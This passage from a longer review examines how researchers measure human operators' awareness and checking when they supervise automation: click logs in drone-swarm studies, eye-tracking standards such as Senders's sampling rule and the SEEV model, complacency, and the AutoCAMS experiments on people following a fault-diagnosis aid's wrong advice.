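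Once a window was open, the operator could read it repeatedly without another click. The target windows that operators used stayed open for an average of 24% of the decision when every drone was shown and 28% with single symbols. Operators who kept an important window open could therefore answer the probes well even if the log showed little activity.

Cody's log did not identify which collective an operator had right-clicked, so the researchers left right-clicks on collectives out of both groups' click counts around the awareness questions. Operators in each group made about 31 of these clicks per trial. Sixteen of the 24 questions relied on a target's or collective's window, so the omitted clicks could have been relevant to some of the answers.

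The probes also came at regular intervals, so after a few questions an operator could have learned that the next would arrive in about a minute. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that operators may have prepared by opening or closing target windows, which would have improved their answers. The checks in the 15 seconds before a probe might therefore reflect preparation for a question more than ordinary supervision of the swarm. Unpredictable timing would have made such preparation much harder.

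Clicks made while an operator is answering a question are even harder to interpret. Operators who already know the answer have no need to click, while those who do not know it may click until they find it. An operator who clicks more can therefore have been less aware when the question began and still answer correctly. Without SPAM's response times, researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether an operator already knew the answer or found it by clicking.

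### Distance as a substitute for gaze

The researchers had no eye tracker, so they tried to estimate attention from where operators clicked. They identified the object each question was about and measured how far from it the operator was clicking on the screen. If the question was "What collectives are investigating Target 3?" and the operator clicked on Collective IV, they measured the straight-line distance in pixels between Target 3 and Collective IV. A short distance was meant to show that the operator was already attending to the right part of the map.

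In the 15 seconds before a probe, the average distance was 767 pixels on the display with every drone and 821 on the other. On the first display, shorter distances correlated weakly with better answers to level 1 questions (−0.18). No other correlation with this distance was significant in the comparison under M2.

The distances suggest the measure captured very little. The researchers give the screen area as 2,073,600 pixels, which matches a standard 1920 by 1080 display. Two points chosen at random on such a screen are about 800 pixels apart on average, almost the same as the distances they found. The distances were no shorter while operators were answering (764 and 828 pixels), although by then the operators knew which object the question concerned. The comparison with random points is approximate, because the map filled just part of the screen and the size of the Vanderbilt screen is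 unknown.

Operators had good reasons to click far from the object in question. They may have been finishing a command for another collective, and the command buttons were in a corner of the screen. On the display that showed every drone, they could also drag an information window away from its target. An operator could have been reading about Target 3 in a window on the other side of the map, and the log did not record where the windows were.

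Roundtree and colleagues recommend an eye tracker because it would show which symbols and windows an operator looked at in each of the three periods, and for how long, including looks that needed no click. They accept that correlating interactions with probe accuracy can show whether an action helped with an answer but "does not necessarily provide insight regarding comprehension".

### Changing the display and the autonomy together

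In the follow-up, Roundtree and colleagues added the same operators' trials with M3, in which the operator makes every decision. This gave them four combinations of display and autonomy. If a certain click were a stable sign of awareness, its correlation with accuracy should have kept the same sign in all four. The significant correlations were:

| | Every drone shown | One symbol per collective |
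|---|---|---|
| M2, left-clicks on collectives | None | None |
| M2, right-clicks on targets | 0.17 (all questions) and 0.37 (level 2), before | None |
| M3, left-clicks on collectives | −0.26 before and −0.33 while asked (both level 3) | 0.13 (all questions) and 0.22 (level 1), while asked |
| M3, right-clicks on targets | 0.11 (all questions) and 0.20 (level 1), before | −0.24 before and −0.21 while asked (both level 1) |

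The direction of the correlations changed with the display. Under M3, operators who saw every drone answered level 1 questions better after more right-clicks on targets, while those who saw single symbols answered them worse. Six of the ten significant correlations are positive and four are negative. With 96 possible correlations, about five would have been significant by chance, so some of the ten are probably due to chance. A designer could not safely calibrate a click-based measure of awareness on one display and use it on the other.

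Operators could also click less often while keeping windows open for longer. With every drone shown, right-clicks on targets in the 15 seconds before a probe fell from 1.68 under M2 to 1.04 under M3, but operators kept the window for the target they eventually chose open for 51% of the decision time under M3, compared with 22% under M2. With single symbols, right-clicks on targets fell from 1.52 to 1.17, and the chosen target's window again stayed open longer under M3.

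The follow-up accounted for open windows indirectly by measuring clutter, the percentage of the screen that objects covered. Most of the difference in clutter between operators came from windows. On the single-symbol display under M3, operators with more clutter before a probe gave better answers to level 3 questions, with a correlation of 0.45, stronger than any in the table. On the display with every drone, clutter did not correlate with accuracy under either model. The correlation on the single-symbol display is a reason to record what is on the screen as well as what the operator clicks, though researchers cannot tell from clutter alone which window was useful.

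The new data also weaken the pattern in Cody's results, where observations rose along with level 1 and level 2 scores. When the display showed every drone, collective observations fell from 78% to 59% under M3, while level 1 accuracy rose from 59% to 80% and level 2 accuracy fell from 72% to 65%. The earlier pattern may therefore have depended on Cody's display or been a coincidence.

Target observations were much more common when operators could see every drone than when they saw single symbols (60% versus 23% under M2), even though the operators who saw every drone knew less. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that some of these clicks came from operators confusing the numbers of targets and collectives, in which case a high count was a sign of confusion.

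Level 3 accuracy also fell under M3 when the display showed every drone, from 65% to 52%. This fall was not statistically significant, but it was as large as the one with single symbols, which suggests that the poor predictions under M3 were not specific to one display. However, both groups did M3 last, so the follow-up does not rule out an effect of order.

### When every look costs a click

Researchers who study how people choose between options have long used a cleaner log. Mouselab, a computer program for such experiments, hides the facts about each option in boxes. A person choosing an apartment might see a grid with one row for each apartment and columns for rent, size and distance from work. Moving the pointer to a box, or clicking on it in some versions, reveals its contents, and the box closes when the pointer leaves. The program records which boxes the person opened, in what order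 and for how long.

This design avoids several faults of the swarm log. The only reason to open a box is to read it, rather than, for example, to start a command, and the person cannot leave several boxes open and read them later. The resulting log is a fairly complete record of what the person had the chance to read, though it cannot show whether they understood or remembered it.

The disadvantage is that the recording method changes the behaviour. Moving a pointer takes more time and effort than moving the eyes, so people have a reason to open fewer boxes, plan their search and rely on memory. In 1996 Gerald Lohse and Eric Johnson compared Mouselab with eye tracking while people chose between apartments and between gambles. With Mouselab, people took longer to acquire information and searched more systematically. A researcher using only Mouselab might have mistaken this systematic search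 for how people normally decide.

The effort of a click could matter even more in supervision, because the information keeps changing. The rent of an apartment in an experiment stays the same, so remembering it is as good as looking again, but a collective's support for a target can change within seconds. Suppose an operator wants to compare the support for two targets ten times during a decision. If the windows stay open, this takes two clicks. If each window closed after every look, it would take twenty, and the operator might make only three comparisons and rely on old figures in between. The log would then show more accurately what the operator had read, but the operator would know less about the swarm.

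The two swarm displays also differed in how much effort it took to get the same information. Operators who saw every drone could judge support roughly by watching the streams of drones, while those with single symbols often had to open a window to see which collective was supporting a target. Roundtree and colleagues propose putting the percentages on the target symbols, which would make these checks almost effortless. Operators would probably right-click less and know more, so click counts from before and after the change would not be comparable measures of awareness.

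## Watching dials: how often an observer needs to look

The swarm experiments could not show whether operators checked often enough, because nobody had worked out how often they needed to check. This is easier to work out for a dial with a moving pointer. In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders used communication theory to calculate how often a person must look at a dial to keep track of it, and filmed people's eyes to see whether they looked that often.

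### The sampling rule

The required rate depends on how fast the pointer fluctuates. A signal's bandwidth, W, is the highest frequency it contains, in hertz (cycles per second). A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz has no component that completes a cycle in less than 20 seconds. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, an observer who takes evenly spaced readings needs 2W of them per second to reconstruct the signal. For this pointer the rate is

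2 × 0.05 = 0.1 looks per second,

or one look every 10 seconds. A pointer with a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz needs almost one look per second. With fewer looks, a slow movement and a fast one could produce the same readings, and the observer could not tell them apart.

Reconstructing the pointer's position at a given moment with the theorem requires readings from both before and after that moment, but a supervisor watching a live display has only the earlier ones. Someone who looks every 10 seconds could work out later when the pointer crossed a danger mark, but might notice the crossing almost 10 seconds late. The rule also leaves out how much each dial matters, and it assumes that a look reveals only the pointer's position. An observer who can also see how fast the pointer is moving needs half as many looks, W per second.

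### How closely people followed the rule

Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual sampling processes revisited*, describe Senders's experiments and repeat one of them with a modern eye tracker. In the first, published in 1964, five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a set value. The bandwidths ran from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz. Senders filmed the students' eyes for three minutes of each hour and found that their looks at a dial closely followed a straight line (a correlation of 0.98):

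looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W.

The slope is a little steeper than the rule's 2W, so these observers looked slightly more often than they needed to.

Senders then had five high school students, who trained for at least ten hours, watch six dials. The frequency of their looks again fell almost exactly on a straight line, but this line, 0.18 + 0.61W, was much flatter. The table compares it with the rule.

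| Bandwidth of dial | Looks per minute under the 2W rule | Looks per minute on Senders's six-dial line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 4 | 12 |
| 0.05 Hz | 6 | 13 |
| 0.12 Hz | 14 | 15 |
| 0.20 Hz | 24 | 18 |
| 0.32 Hz | 38 | 23 |
| 0.48 Hz | 58 | 28 |
| All six | 144 | 109 |

The students looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the rule required and at the fastest about half as often. The undergraduates had followed the rule, but the total amount of movement cannot explain the difference, because the bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in both experiments. Senders suspected that the students forgot where the two slowest pointers were and looked again, which left less time for the fast ones. The students may also have read the pointers' speed, but that would only lower the slope from 2 to 1 and would not explain why the slopes differed between the two experiments.

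### The replication

Senders's equipment could not record the pointers and the eyes together, so the films could not show whether people looked at a dial because of what its pointer was doing at that moment. Eisma and colleagues recorded both at once. They showed 86 university students seven 90-second videos of six dials with the bandwidths in the table, and asked them to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line.

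The students' looking rates correlated at 0.99 with those of Senders's six-dial observers. The slope was 0.61 in the first video they saw and 0.68 in the last. The students had practised for 20 seconds with a single dial, although Senders had thought the theory applied only to skilled observers who had learned each dial's bandwidth.

They could manage with so little practice because they responded to the pointers' current state. A student was two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the line as when it was 45 degrees away. Students also looked more at a dial when its pointer was moving fast, even if it was usually slow. They must have picked up some of this in peripheral vision before they looked directly. In a pilot test with larger dials and upright lines, one person did the task satisfactorily while looking only at the centre of the screen. An eye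 tracker can therefore miss some of what an observer sees.

The slope also depended on how the dials were arranged. It was 1.00 with the fastest dials in the middle of the display, but only 0.44 in the arrangement that required the most eye movement, with fast dials in the corners, because the students looked less at the fast dials and more at the slow ones in between. So when a supervisor seems to neglect an important reading, the cause may just be a badly arranged display.

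Looking as often as the 2W rule requires did not guarantee good detection. The students looked at the slowest dial far more often than 2W but caught only 31% of its crossings, compared with at least 47% on each of the others. They had to press within half a second of a crossing, and someone who looks every five seconds or so will often be too late. The 2W rule is therefore incomplete as a standard for required checks when a task demands a quick response, because it specifies only the number of looks per minute, and success also depends on their timing.

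### Complacency and missed signals

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki applied the idea of a required rate to complacency in 2000. Experimenters had been calling operators complacent mainly for failing to notice automation faults. Moray and Inagaki objected that even an ideal observer with several displays to watch will miss some signals. Suppose the best strategy allows a brief look at one display every four seconds, and each fault appears there for two seconds. An operator who follows that strategy will miss about half the faults. To show complacency, a researcher therefore has to show that the operator looked less often than the best strategy requires. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on an aviation consultancy's website, quotes their warning that calling an operator complacent blames them for what may be poor system design.

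Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated such a strategy for a simple flight simulation. Twenty-four people used a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle, kept two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four engine gauges. They did all three tasks at once and were told that the tasks were equally important. An automatic system corrected most gauge malfunctions. When it failed to, the operator had ten seconds to notice and correct the gauge by hand. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The automation corrected 14 of them for one group and 9 for another, and switched between these two levels for everyone else.

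To find the best strategy, Bagheri and Jamieson had a few people look at each task at fixed rates, paced by a metronome, and measured their error at each rate. For the gauges, error was the percentage of automation failures missed. For the other two tasks, it was the percentage of time the aircraft or the fuel was outside its limits. They fitted a curve to each set of results and looked for the combination of rates with the lowest total error, allowing one look per second overall. The best combination was a look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, at the aircraft every 1.5 seconds and at the fuel every 8.5 seconds. They treat this as a reference point and do not expect anyone to achieve it, because real operators also have to look down at the keyboard.

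The best rate of looking at the gauges was almost the same whether the automation was reliable or not. Failures came at random and without warning, so a given rate of looking would catch the same percentage of them in either case. But this result depends on scoring misses as a percentage. In the model, missing half the failures carries the same penalty whether that means one failure in a block with reliable automation or three or four in a block without it. If each missed failure carried the same penalty instead, operators with reliable automation would lose less by neglecting the gauges and could reasonably look at them less often. Whether an operator counts as complacent therefore depends partly on a judgement about how serious missed failures are.

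The group with constantly reliable automation looked at the gauges less often than this standard requires, and less often than the other groups did. Their monitoring got worse over the first three blocks and then improved, and by the eighth of the twelve blocks it was similar to the other groups'. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this was not complacency, because complacency should grow as people get used to reliable automation. By Moray and Inagaki's definition, though, the operators do look complacent in the early blocks and recover in the later ones.

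The group still detected significantly fewer failures than the others after their looking had improved. This may be partly because each block contained only two failures, which makes the detection scores unreliable. The group may also have looked without noticing the failures. In either case, a researcher would have needed both the eye movements and the detection scores to see that looking had improved while detection remained worse than in the other groups.

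A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automation for their attention. This is when operators most need to ration their looks, and when researchers without a standard for how often to look have the most trouble telling complacency from sensible rationing.

### The SEEV model

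A standard for real work must account for how much each source of information matters. In 1950 Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 40 pilots during landings and used how often the pilots looked at an instrument as a measure of its importance. Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked most at the instruments that moved fastest. Jaime Carbonell's model from the 1960s combines the two ideas. In it, the observer looks next at the instrument with the highest risk, which depends on how serious it would be for the pointer to exceed a limit and how likely it is to have done so since the last look. That likelihood grows with the time since the last look.

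The most widely used model today is SEEV, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed from studies of pilots. It predicts the probability, P, that a person will attend to an area of a display from four factors:

P = s × salience − f × effort + x × expectancy + v × value.

Salience is how much the area stands out, and effort is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it. Expectancy is how often the person expects the information there to change, which corresponds to Senders's bandwidth. Value is how important the information is to the task. The letters s, f, x and v are weights that the researcher chooses or estimates.

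Salience and effort describe what draws or discourages a look, whether or not the look is useful, so researchers who want a standard for where an observer should look often set s and f to zero and keep only expectancy and value. Suppose a drone supervisor has a map that changes often and matters a lot (3 for expectancy and 3 for value), a battery panel that changes slowly but matters as much (1 and 3), and a weather panel that changes slowly and matters little (1 and 1). With equal weights, the totals are 6, 4 and 2, so the supervisor should spend half of their looking time on the map, a third on the battery panel and a sixth on the weather panel.

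Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, tested whether people who look where this reduced model predicts also know more. Sixty-one anaesthetists wore eye trackers while they put a mannequin under simulated anaesthesia. Several things changed as they inserted the breathing tube, including the patient's heart rate, which fell from 74 to 51 beats per minute. Immediately afterwards, the anaesthetists left the room and answered questions about what had happened. To score how well each person's looking matched the model, the researchers correlated the predicted and actual shares of time spent looking at four groups of objects, such as the patient and the monitoring equipment.

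Anaesthetists who matched the model better while inserting the tube scored slightly higher on level 1 questions, with a correlation of 0.26. The researchers tested six such correlations and found two significant, but neither would remain significant after correction for six tests. An expert also judged from all the answers, including those on levels 2 and 3, whether each person understood the patient's condition. The study detected no difference in how well the model matched the 16 judged to understand it and the 45 judged not to.

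Time spent looking at the monitoring equipment predicted level 1 scores by itself as well as the whole model did (also 0.26). Everyone also matched the model to much the same degree, because they all spent most of the time looking at the patient while inserting the tube, about 92% on average.

The anaesthetists looked roughly where the model predicted, yet only 13 of the 61 noticed the fall in heart rate. The anaesthetists spent less than 1% of this phase looking at the monitoring equipment. An observer can meet a standard based on shares of time without ever glancing at the right display during the few seconds when it matters. Some of the 13 may have heard the change, which an eye tracker cannot record.

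*Modeling eye movement in dynamic interactive tasks for maximizing situation awareness* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses expectancy and value to predict the order in which people look at areas of a display, as well as the share of looks each area gets. The model represents awareness as a list with a 1 or 0 for each area. Looking at an area sets its entry to 1, and the entry returns to 0 if the information changes while the person is looking elsewhere. The model receives a reward, equal to the area's value, for each look that turns a 0 into a 1, and plans several looks ahead to maximize its total reward. Its predicted shares of looks correlated at 0.93 with data from a flight simulator, and its predicted shifts between areas at 0.95.

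These correlations suggest that experienced pilots distribute their looks efficiently. They provide little evidence about whether the pilots took in what they saw, because the model assumes that a pilot who looks at the altimeter always registers the altitude.

### Gaze entropy

Some researchers describe how people look without first deciding where they ought to look. Gaze entropy measures how spread out or unpredictable a person's looks are. If pᵢ is the share of looks that go to area i, stationary gaze entropy is

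H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

It is 0 when the person looks at only one area and highest when they look at all areas equally. With three areas the highest value is about 1.58 bits. Gaze transition entropy instead measures how hard it is to predict the next area from the present one:

Hₜ = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from area i to area j. Someone who always goes from the first area to the second, then to the third and back to the first has the highest possible stationary entropy and a transition entropy of 0.

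Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, calculated both kinds of entropy for 39 students using a later version of the flight simulation in Bagheri and Jamieson's study. The students steered with a joystick, monitored gauges with the help of an imperfect alarm, and answered radio messages. When steering was harder, both fell, as the students concentrated on steering. Students who received 16 messages in a session had higher entropy than those who received 4, although the researchers had expected more frequent messages to lower it.

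Cui and colleagues did not measure awareness, so their experiment cannot show whether either change was good or bad. The entropy formula cannot show this either. In Bagheri and Jamieson's best strategy, 65% of looks go to the aircraft, 23% to the gauges and 12% to the fuel, which gives a stationary entropy of about 1.25 bits. An operator who swapped the shares for the aircraft and the fuel would have the same entropy but would fly badly. Researchers can use entropy to detect a change in how a supervisor looks, but they still need a standard to judge the change.

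### Looking at the right dial at the right time

A standard can also be based on the events a supervisor must notice. De Winter, Eisma and colleagues did this in *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment* (2018), using data from the 86 students who watched the six dials. For each pointer crossing, they recorded whether the student looked at that dial within half a second before or after the pointer crossed its line. A student's awareness score was the percentage of crossings they looked at, so looking more often raised the score only if the extra looks caught more crossings.

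They compared this score with a freeze probe. After each video the screen went blank, and the students drew the position of each pointer on a paper form. An answer counted as correct if the student drew the pointer on the proper side of the line, so guessing would give 50%. The students averaged 58%. They measured performance as the percentage of crossings for which the student pressed the space bar within half a second.

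Students who looked at more of the crossings also detected more of them, with a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.20 between probe scores and detection. De Winter and colleagues concluded that eye movements measure situational awareness more effectively than memory probes do.

For individual crossings, the relation between looking and detecting was weaker, with a correlation of 0.31:

| | Crossings | Detected |
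|---|---|---|
| Student looked at the dial | 34,284 | 61% |
| Student did not look at the dial | 18,343 | 28% |

Students did not respond to 39% of the crossings they looked at. Peripheral vision must explain some of the 28% detected without a look. Others were probably detected by accident, because pointers crossed their lines about once a second across the six dials, and a press meant for one dial could count as a response to another.

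The comparison with the probes was probably unfair. The looking score and the detection score both describe what a student did in the same one-second period around the same event. Crossings are hard to detect without looking, so looking was almost part of the task, and a high correlation between the two scores is not very surprising. The probes instead tested whether students remembered the pointers' positions at the end of the video. De Winter and colleagues criticise measures that define awareness by performance as circular, but their own score is nearly circular too. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether it predicts later performance.

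The probe scores were also much less precise. Each student's looking score came from about 610 crossings, while the probe score came from 42 answers that were nearly all guesses. With 42 answers and an average of 58%, luck alone would give the students' scores a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points, compared with the reported 8.6. Luck may therefore account for roughly three-quarters of the variance in probe scores (7.6² divided by 8.6²), and a score with so much luck in it cannot correlate strongly with anything. Removing the luck would raise the correlation of 0.20 to about 0.4, still well below 0.78.

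The task gave the students little to understand and little reason to remember the pointers. When they had to say which dial they would respond to next, they were right 17.1% of the time, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among six dials. Because the pointers moved at random, there was almost nothing to project, so the experiment could not test level 3 awareness. A supervisor of real equipment, by contrast, can learn why a reading is rising and what will follow.

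Grundgeiger and colleagues report, from correspondence with de Winter, that the looking scores correlated at only 0.10 with the probe scores. This is the most direct evidence on whether looking can be used to measure knowledge, since neither score came from the students' responses to the crossings, but noise in the probe scores limits how much it can show. For a fairer comparison, researchers could use each student's looking in some videos to predict detection in others, and stop the videos just after a crossing to ask about that dial.

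The event-based score still improves on the click counts from the swarm experiments, which counted every check equally, whether or not anything needed checking. But researchers can calculate the score only if they know what mattered and when. For the dials, the computer that moved the pointers supplied this information. For a car or a drone, someone has to decide which objects are relevant, and a sensor has to detect them.

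### The dispute over probes and over the concept

De Winter and colleagues add to the case against freeze probes. They cite a driving experiment in which people lost information about the surrounding cars during the 14 seconds it took to report it. People also do many skilled things automatically and may respond correctly to information they cannot report. And they leave information in the environment when they know where to find it, which can make SAGAT scores a misleading guide to choosing equipment. In a planning task that de Winter and colleagues cite, teams with the better equipment, video and data links, scored lower than teams with voice alone, apparently because the displays held what they would otherwise have had to remember.

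Freeze probes also give only a few readings in a session, so they can miss quick changes. It is unclear whether they measure anything specific to the situation. In a 2006 study with 89 participants, Durso and colleagues found that adding SAGAT scores to ordinary cognitive tests did not improve predictions of performance in air traffic control. People with good working memory may simply do well at both the job and the probes.

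Endsley answered several of these points in 1995. In her experiments, neither the interruption nor the delay before answering had more than a minor effect on SAGAT scores. She argued that people can often retrieve from long-term memory what they processed automatically, and that multiple-choice questions help them do so. Operators also expect to be questioned, which encourages them to remember. De Winter and colleagues reply that this last point needs testing, because the effort to remember may use up memory that the task requires. Endsley's defence is stronger for information an operator has to keep in mind to understand and predict events than for a number that stays on the screen.

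Other critics object to the concept itself. In 1995 the psychologist John Flach warned that it can lead to circular explanations. An investigator infers from a pilot's error that the pilot lost situational awareness, then explains the error by that loss. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel extended the criticism in 2004, using complacency as their main example. They called such concepts folk models and argued that they replace one label with another, can't be proved wrong and get applied to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to describe what people actually did.

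Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supports the concept of situational awareness. Probes measure awareness separately from performance. An operator with poor awareness may perform well while the automation works, and the concept predicts that the weakness will affect performance only when the automation fails. Experiments can test such predictions, which answers the charge that nothing could refute the concept.

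Their reply works only where researchers have measured awareness independently. Flach's objection still applies to an accident report that infers awareness from the accident and, to a lesser degree, to a score that counts looks made in the same second as the response. Moray and Inagaki's standard answers much of Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about complacency. It replaces the label with the number of looks an operator should make, which researchers can set in advance. They may then find that an operator who missed a failure had looked often enough.

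## Checking the advice of an automatic fault finder

The dial experiments produced a standard for how often people should look. A supervisor who receives advice from a machine also needs to look at the readings that could prove the advice wrong. Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist at the Berlin Institute of Technology, and several colleagues have studied this with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments in which 29 people followed a wrong diagnosis from an automatic aid. Sixteen of them had first opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

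### A life-support system that mostly runs itself

The simulated system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. Occasionally a part of the oxygen or nitrogen supply fails. For example, a sensor breaks, or a valve leaks, blocks or sticks open. An alarm then turns red and the aid displays a diagnosis. A repair takes 60 seconds, during which someone has to control the affected part of the system. The alarm stays red if the repair order was wrong.

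Operators can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent changes. The display hides each of these until the operator clicks on it, and hides it again after 10 seconds. The log is therefore about as complete as Mouselab's. Operators also have two side tasks, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears about twice a minute, so they have a reason to spend less time checking.

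The participants were engineering students who practised diagnosing faults by hand for about four hours before they received the aid. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and warned them to check its diagnoses.

### The share of necessary readings opened

Each fault has its own symptoms, so the researchers could work out which readings an operator needed in order to confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings and others required three or four. The most complex required two readings and two interventions, in which the operator changed something in the system and watched the effect. Each operator's score for a diagnosis was

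necessary readings opened ÷ necessary readings.

Only clicks between the alarm and the first repair order counted, and for the most complex faults the score also included the interventions. If a diagnosis requires four readings and an operator opens three of them, the score is 75%, no matter how many others they open. The researchers based this standard on Moray and Inagaki's work on complacency.

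In the first of the two experiments, 42 students used the aid for three 40-minute blocks, while another 14 diagnosed every fault by hand. Those with the aid opened 93.5% of the necessary readings on average, and this share stayed stable across the blocks. They opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, having learned to save effort where it did no harm. A researcher who counted every click would have seen checking decline and might have called the students increasingly complacent.

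Students checked less when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1% for those of medium complexity and 91.1% for the most complex. The aid came in three versions. One gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the third also carried out the actions once the operator confirmed the diagnosis. Students with the third version skipped the most steps on complex faults. They usually opened the readings but left out the interventions.

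The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a related effect in a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who labelled data with the help of AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The extra effort came after a person had found an error, so it may have discouraged people from correcting errors they had noticed as well as from checking for them.

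### Training with failures

The first experiment to use the score tested whether people check more after they have seen the aid fail. As Manzey and colleagues describe it, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared 24 participants, only some of whom saw the aid fail during training. Many checked less than they needed to, but those who had seen failures checked more. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of the participants followed it, and most of these had not verified it properly.

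A second study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), showed that the benefit was narrow. It varied a different kind of failure. For half of the participants, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training, giving neither an alarm nor a diagnosis. The other half were only told that failures might occur. In the test, the aid correctly diagnosed eleven faults, missed two and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

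Participants who had experienced missed alarms during training kept a closer watch during quiet periods, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 in the other group. When the aid first missed a fault, 18% of them failed to notice it in time, compared with 80% of the others. The other group learned from this and did almost as well when the aid missed a second fault. But the training had no effect on how people checked the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened only about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, and similar shares of both followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

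Bahner and colleagues compare this with a 2006 paper by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which reported the opposite pattern. Participants who had received wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. People apparently learn which function of the aid to distrust. An employer who wants operators to check both alarms and diagnoses would therefore need to train them with failures of both.

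Seeing an aid fail once can make people less likely to follow its wrong advice later. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found this in a larger experiment, first reported in *Misuse of automation* (2010) and included as the second experiment in the 2012 paper. In it, 88 students used the version of the aid that carried out repairs itself. For half of them, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had already seen the aid fail, 2 followed this last diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The number of correct diagnoses before it made no detectable difference, since 6 students followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses and 5 did so after twenty.

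The early failure also sharply lowered students' ratings of their trust in the aid, but this effect faded sooner, after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as trust returned. In the longer sessions they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no early failure. A rising trust rating was therefore a poor sign that someone had begun to check less. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that, in AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less, but the correlation was only −0.29, so trust accounted for about 8% of the variation.

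Bad advice can teach people to check only if they find out that it was bad. In AutoCAMS the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, so anyone who had followed bad advice soon knew it. With many advisers there is no such signal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser only when the experimenters told them the right answers. Without those answers, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them as well as one that had always been right.

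The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's advice replace one's own search for information. In the larger experiment, the early failure reduced the error but did not prevent it entirely. The number of people who followed the wrong advice fell from nine to two.

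### Wrong advice after complete checks

The table shows how many people followed the wrong diagnosis in the three experiments with detailed figures, and how many of them had opened every necessary reading beforehand.

| Experiment | People using the aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms in training (Bahner and colleagues) | 23 | 74% | About 20% |
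| Three versions of the aid (Manzey and colleagues) | 42 | 18 (43%) | 11 |
| One early failure or none (Manzey and colleagues) | 88 | 11 (12.5%) | 5 |

The faults were not too hard to diagnose. In the experiment with three versions of the aid, 13 of the 14 students who worked by hand correctly identified the fault that the aid got wrong. The share of students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three versions.

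The score's ability to identify people who would follow bad advice varied greatly between experiments. In the missed-alarm experiment, those who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, when the aid was still right, while those who later rejected it had opened 89%. In the experiment with three versions of the aid, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. One likely reason is that these students checked so thoroughly that their scores varied little. The share of necessary readings opened can distinguish careless operators from careful ones, but it is much less useful for comparing people who all appear careful.

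### Why people accept advice that the readings contradict

People who open every necessary reading and still accept a wrong diagnosis may not have taken the readings in. They may have taken them in but doubted them, for instance because they suspected a faulty sensor. Or they may have thought the readings were probably right but given more weight to the aid because it had been correct many times before. Manzey and colleagues treat the last two possibilities as one, the discounting of contradictory information.

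Trusting the aid over a reading can be reasonable if the operator doubts their own reading of the display. Suppose an operator believes that the aid is right 95% of the time and that they misread a display 2% of the time. If the aid is right, they will see a contradiction only by misreading. If it is wrong, assume they will always see one. After they see a contradiction, the probability that the aid is right is

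(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.28.

The operator should now reject the diagnosis. Accepting it would be better only if they expected to misread more than about 5% of the time, and in AutoCAMS they could open the reading again to check. A good record therefore does not justify ignoring a clear contradiction, although people may still do so.

The first evidence came from timing. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who followed it spent the same time as before, which suggests that they noticed nothing unusual. But someone who spots a contradiction has to work out the real fault before ordering a repair, so the extra time may be a result of noticing the contradiction and is weak evidence of how carefully each student had read the display. A student who noticed the contradiction but quickly decided to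 trust the aid might also have shown no delay. Manzey and colleagues accepted that the timing data were not conclusive.

The experiment with 88 students therefore included a kind of freeze probe. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the last diagnosis. The student then had to state what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another.

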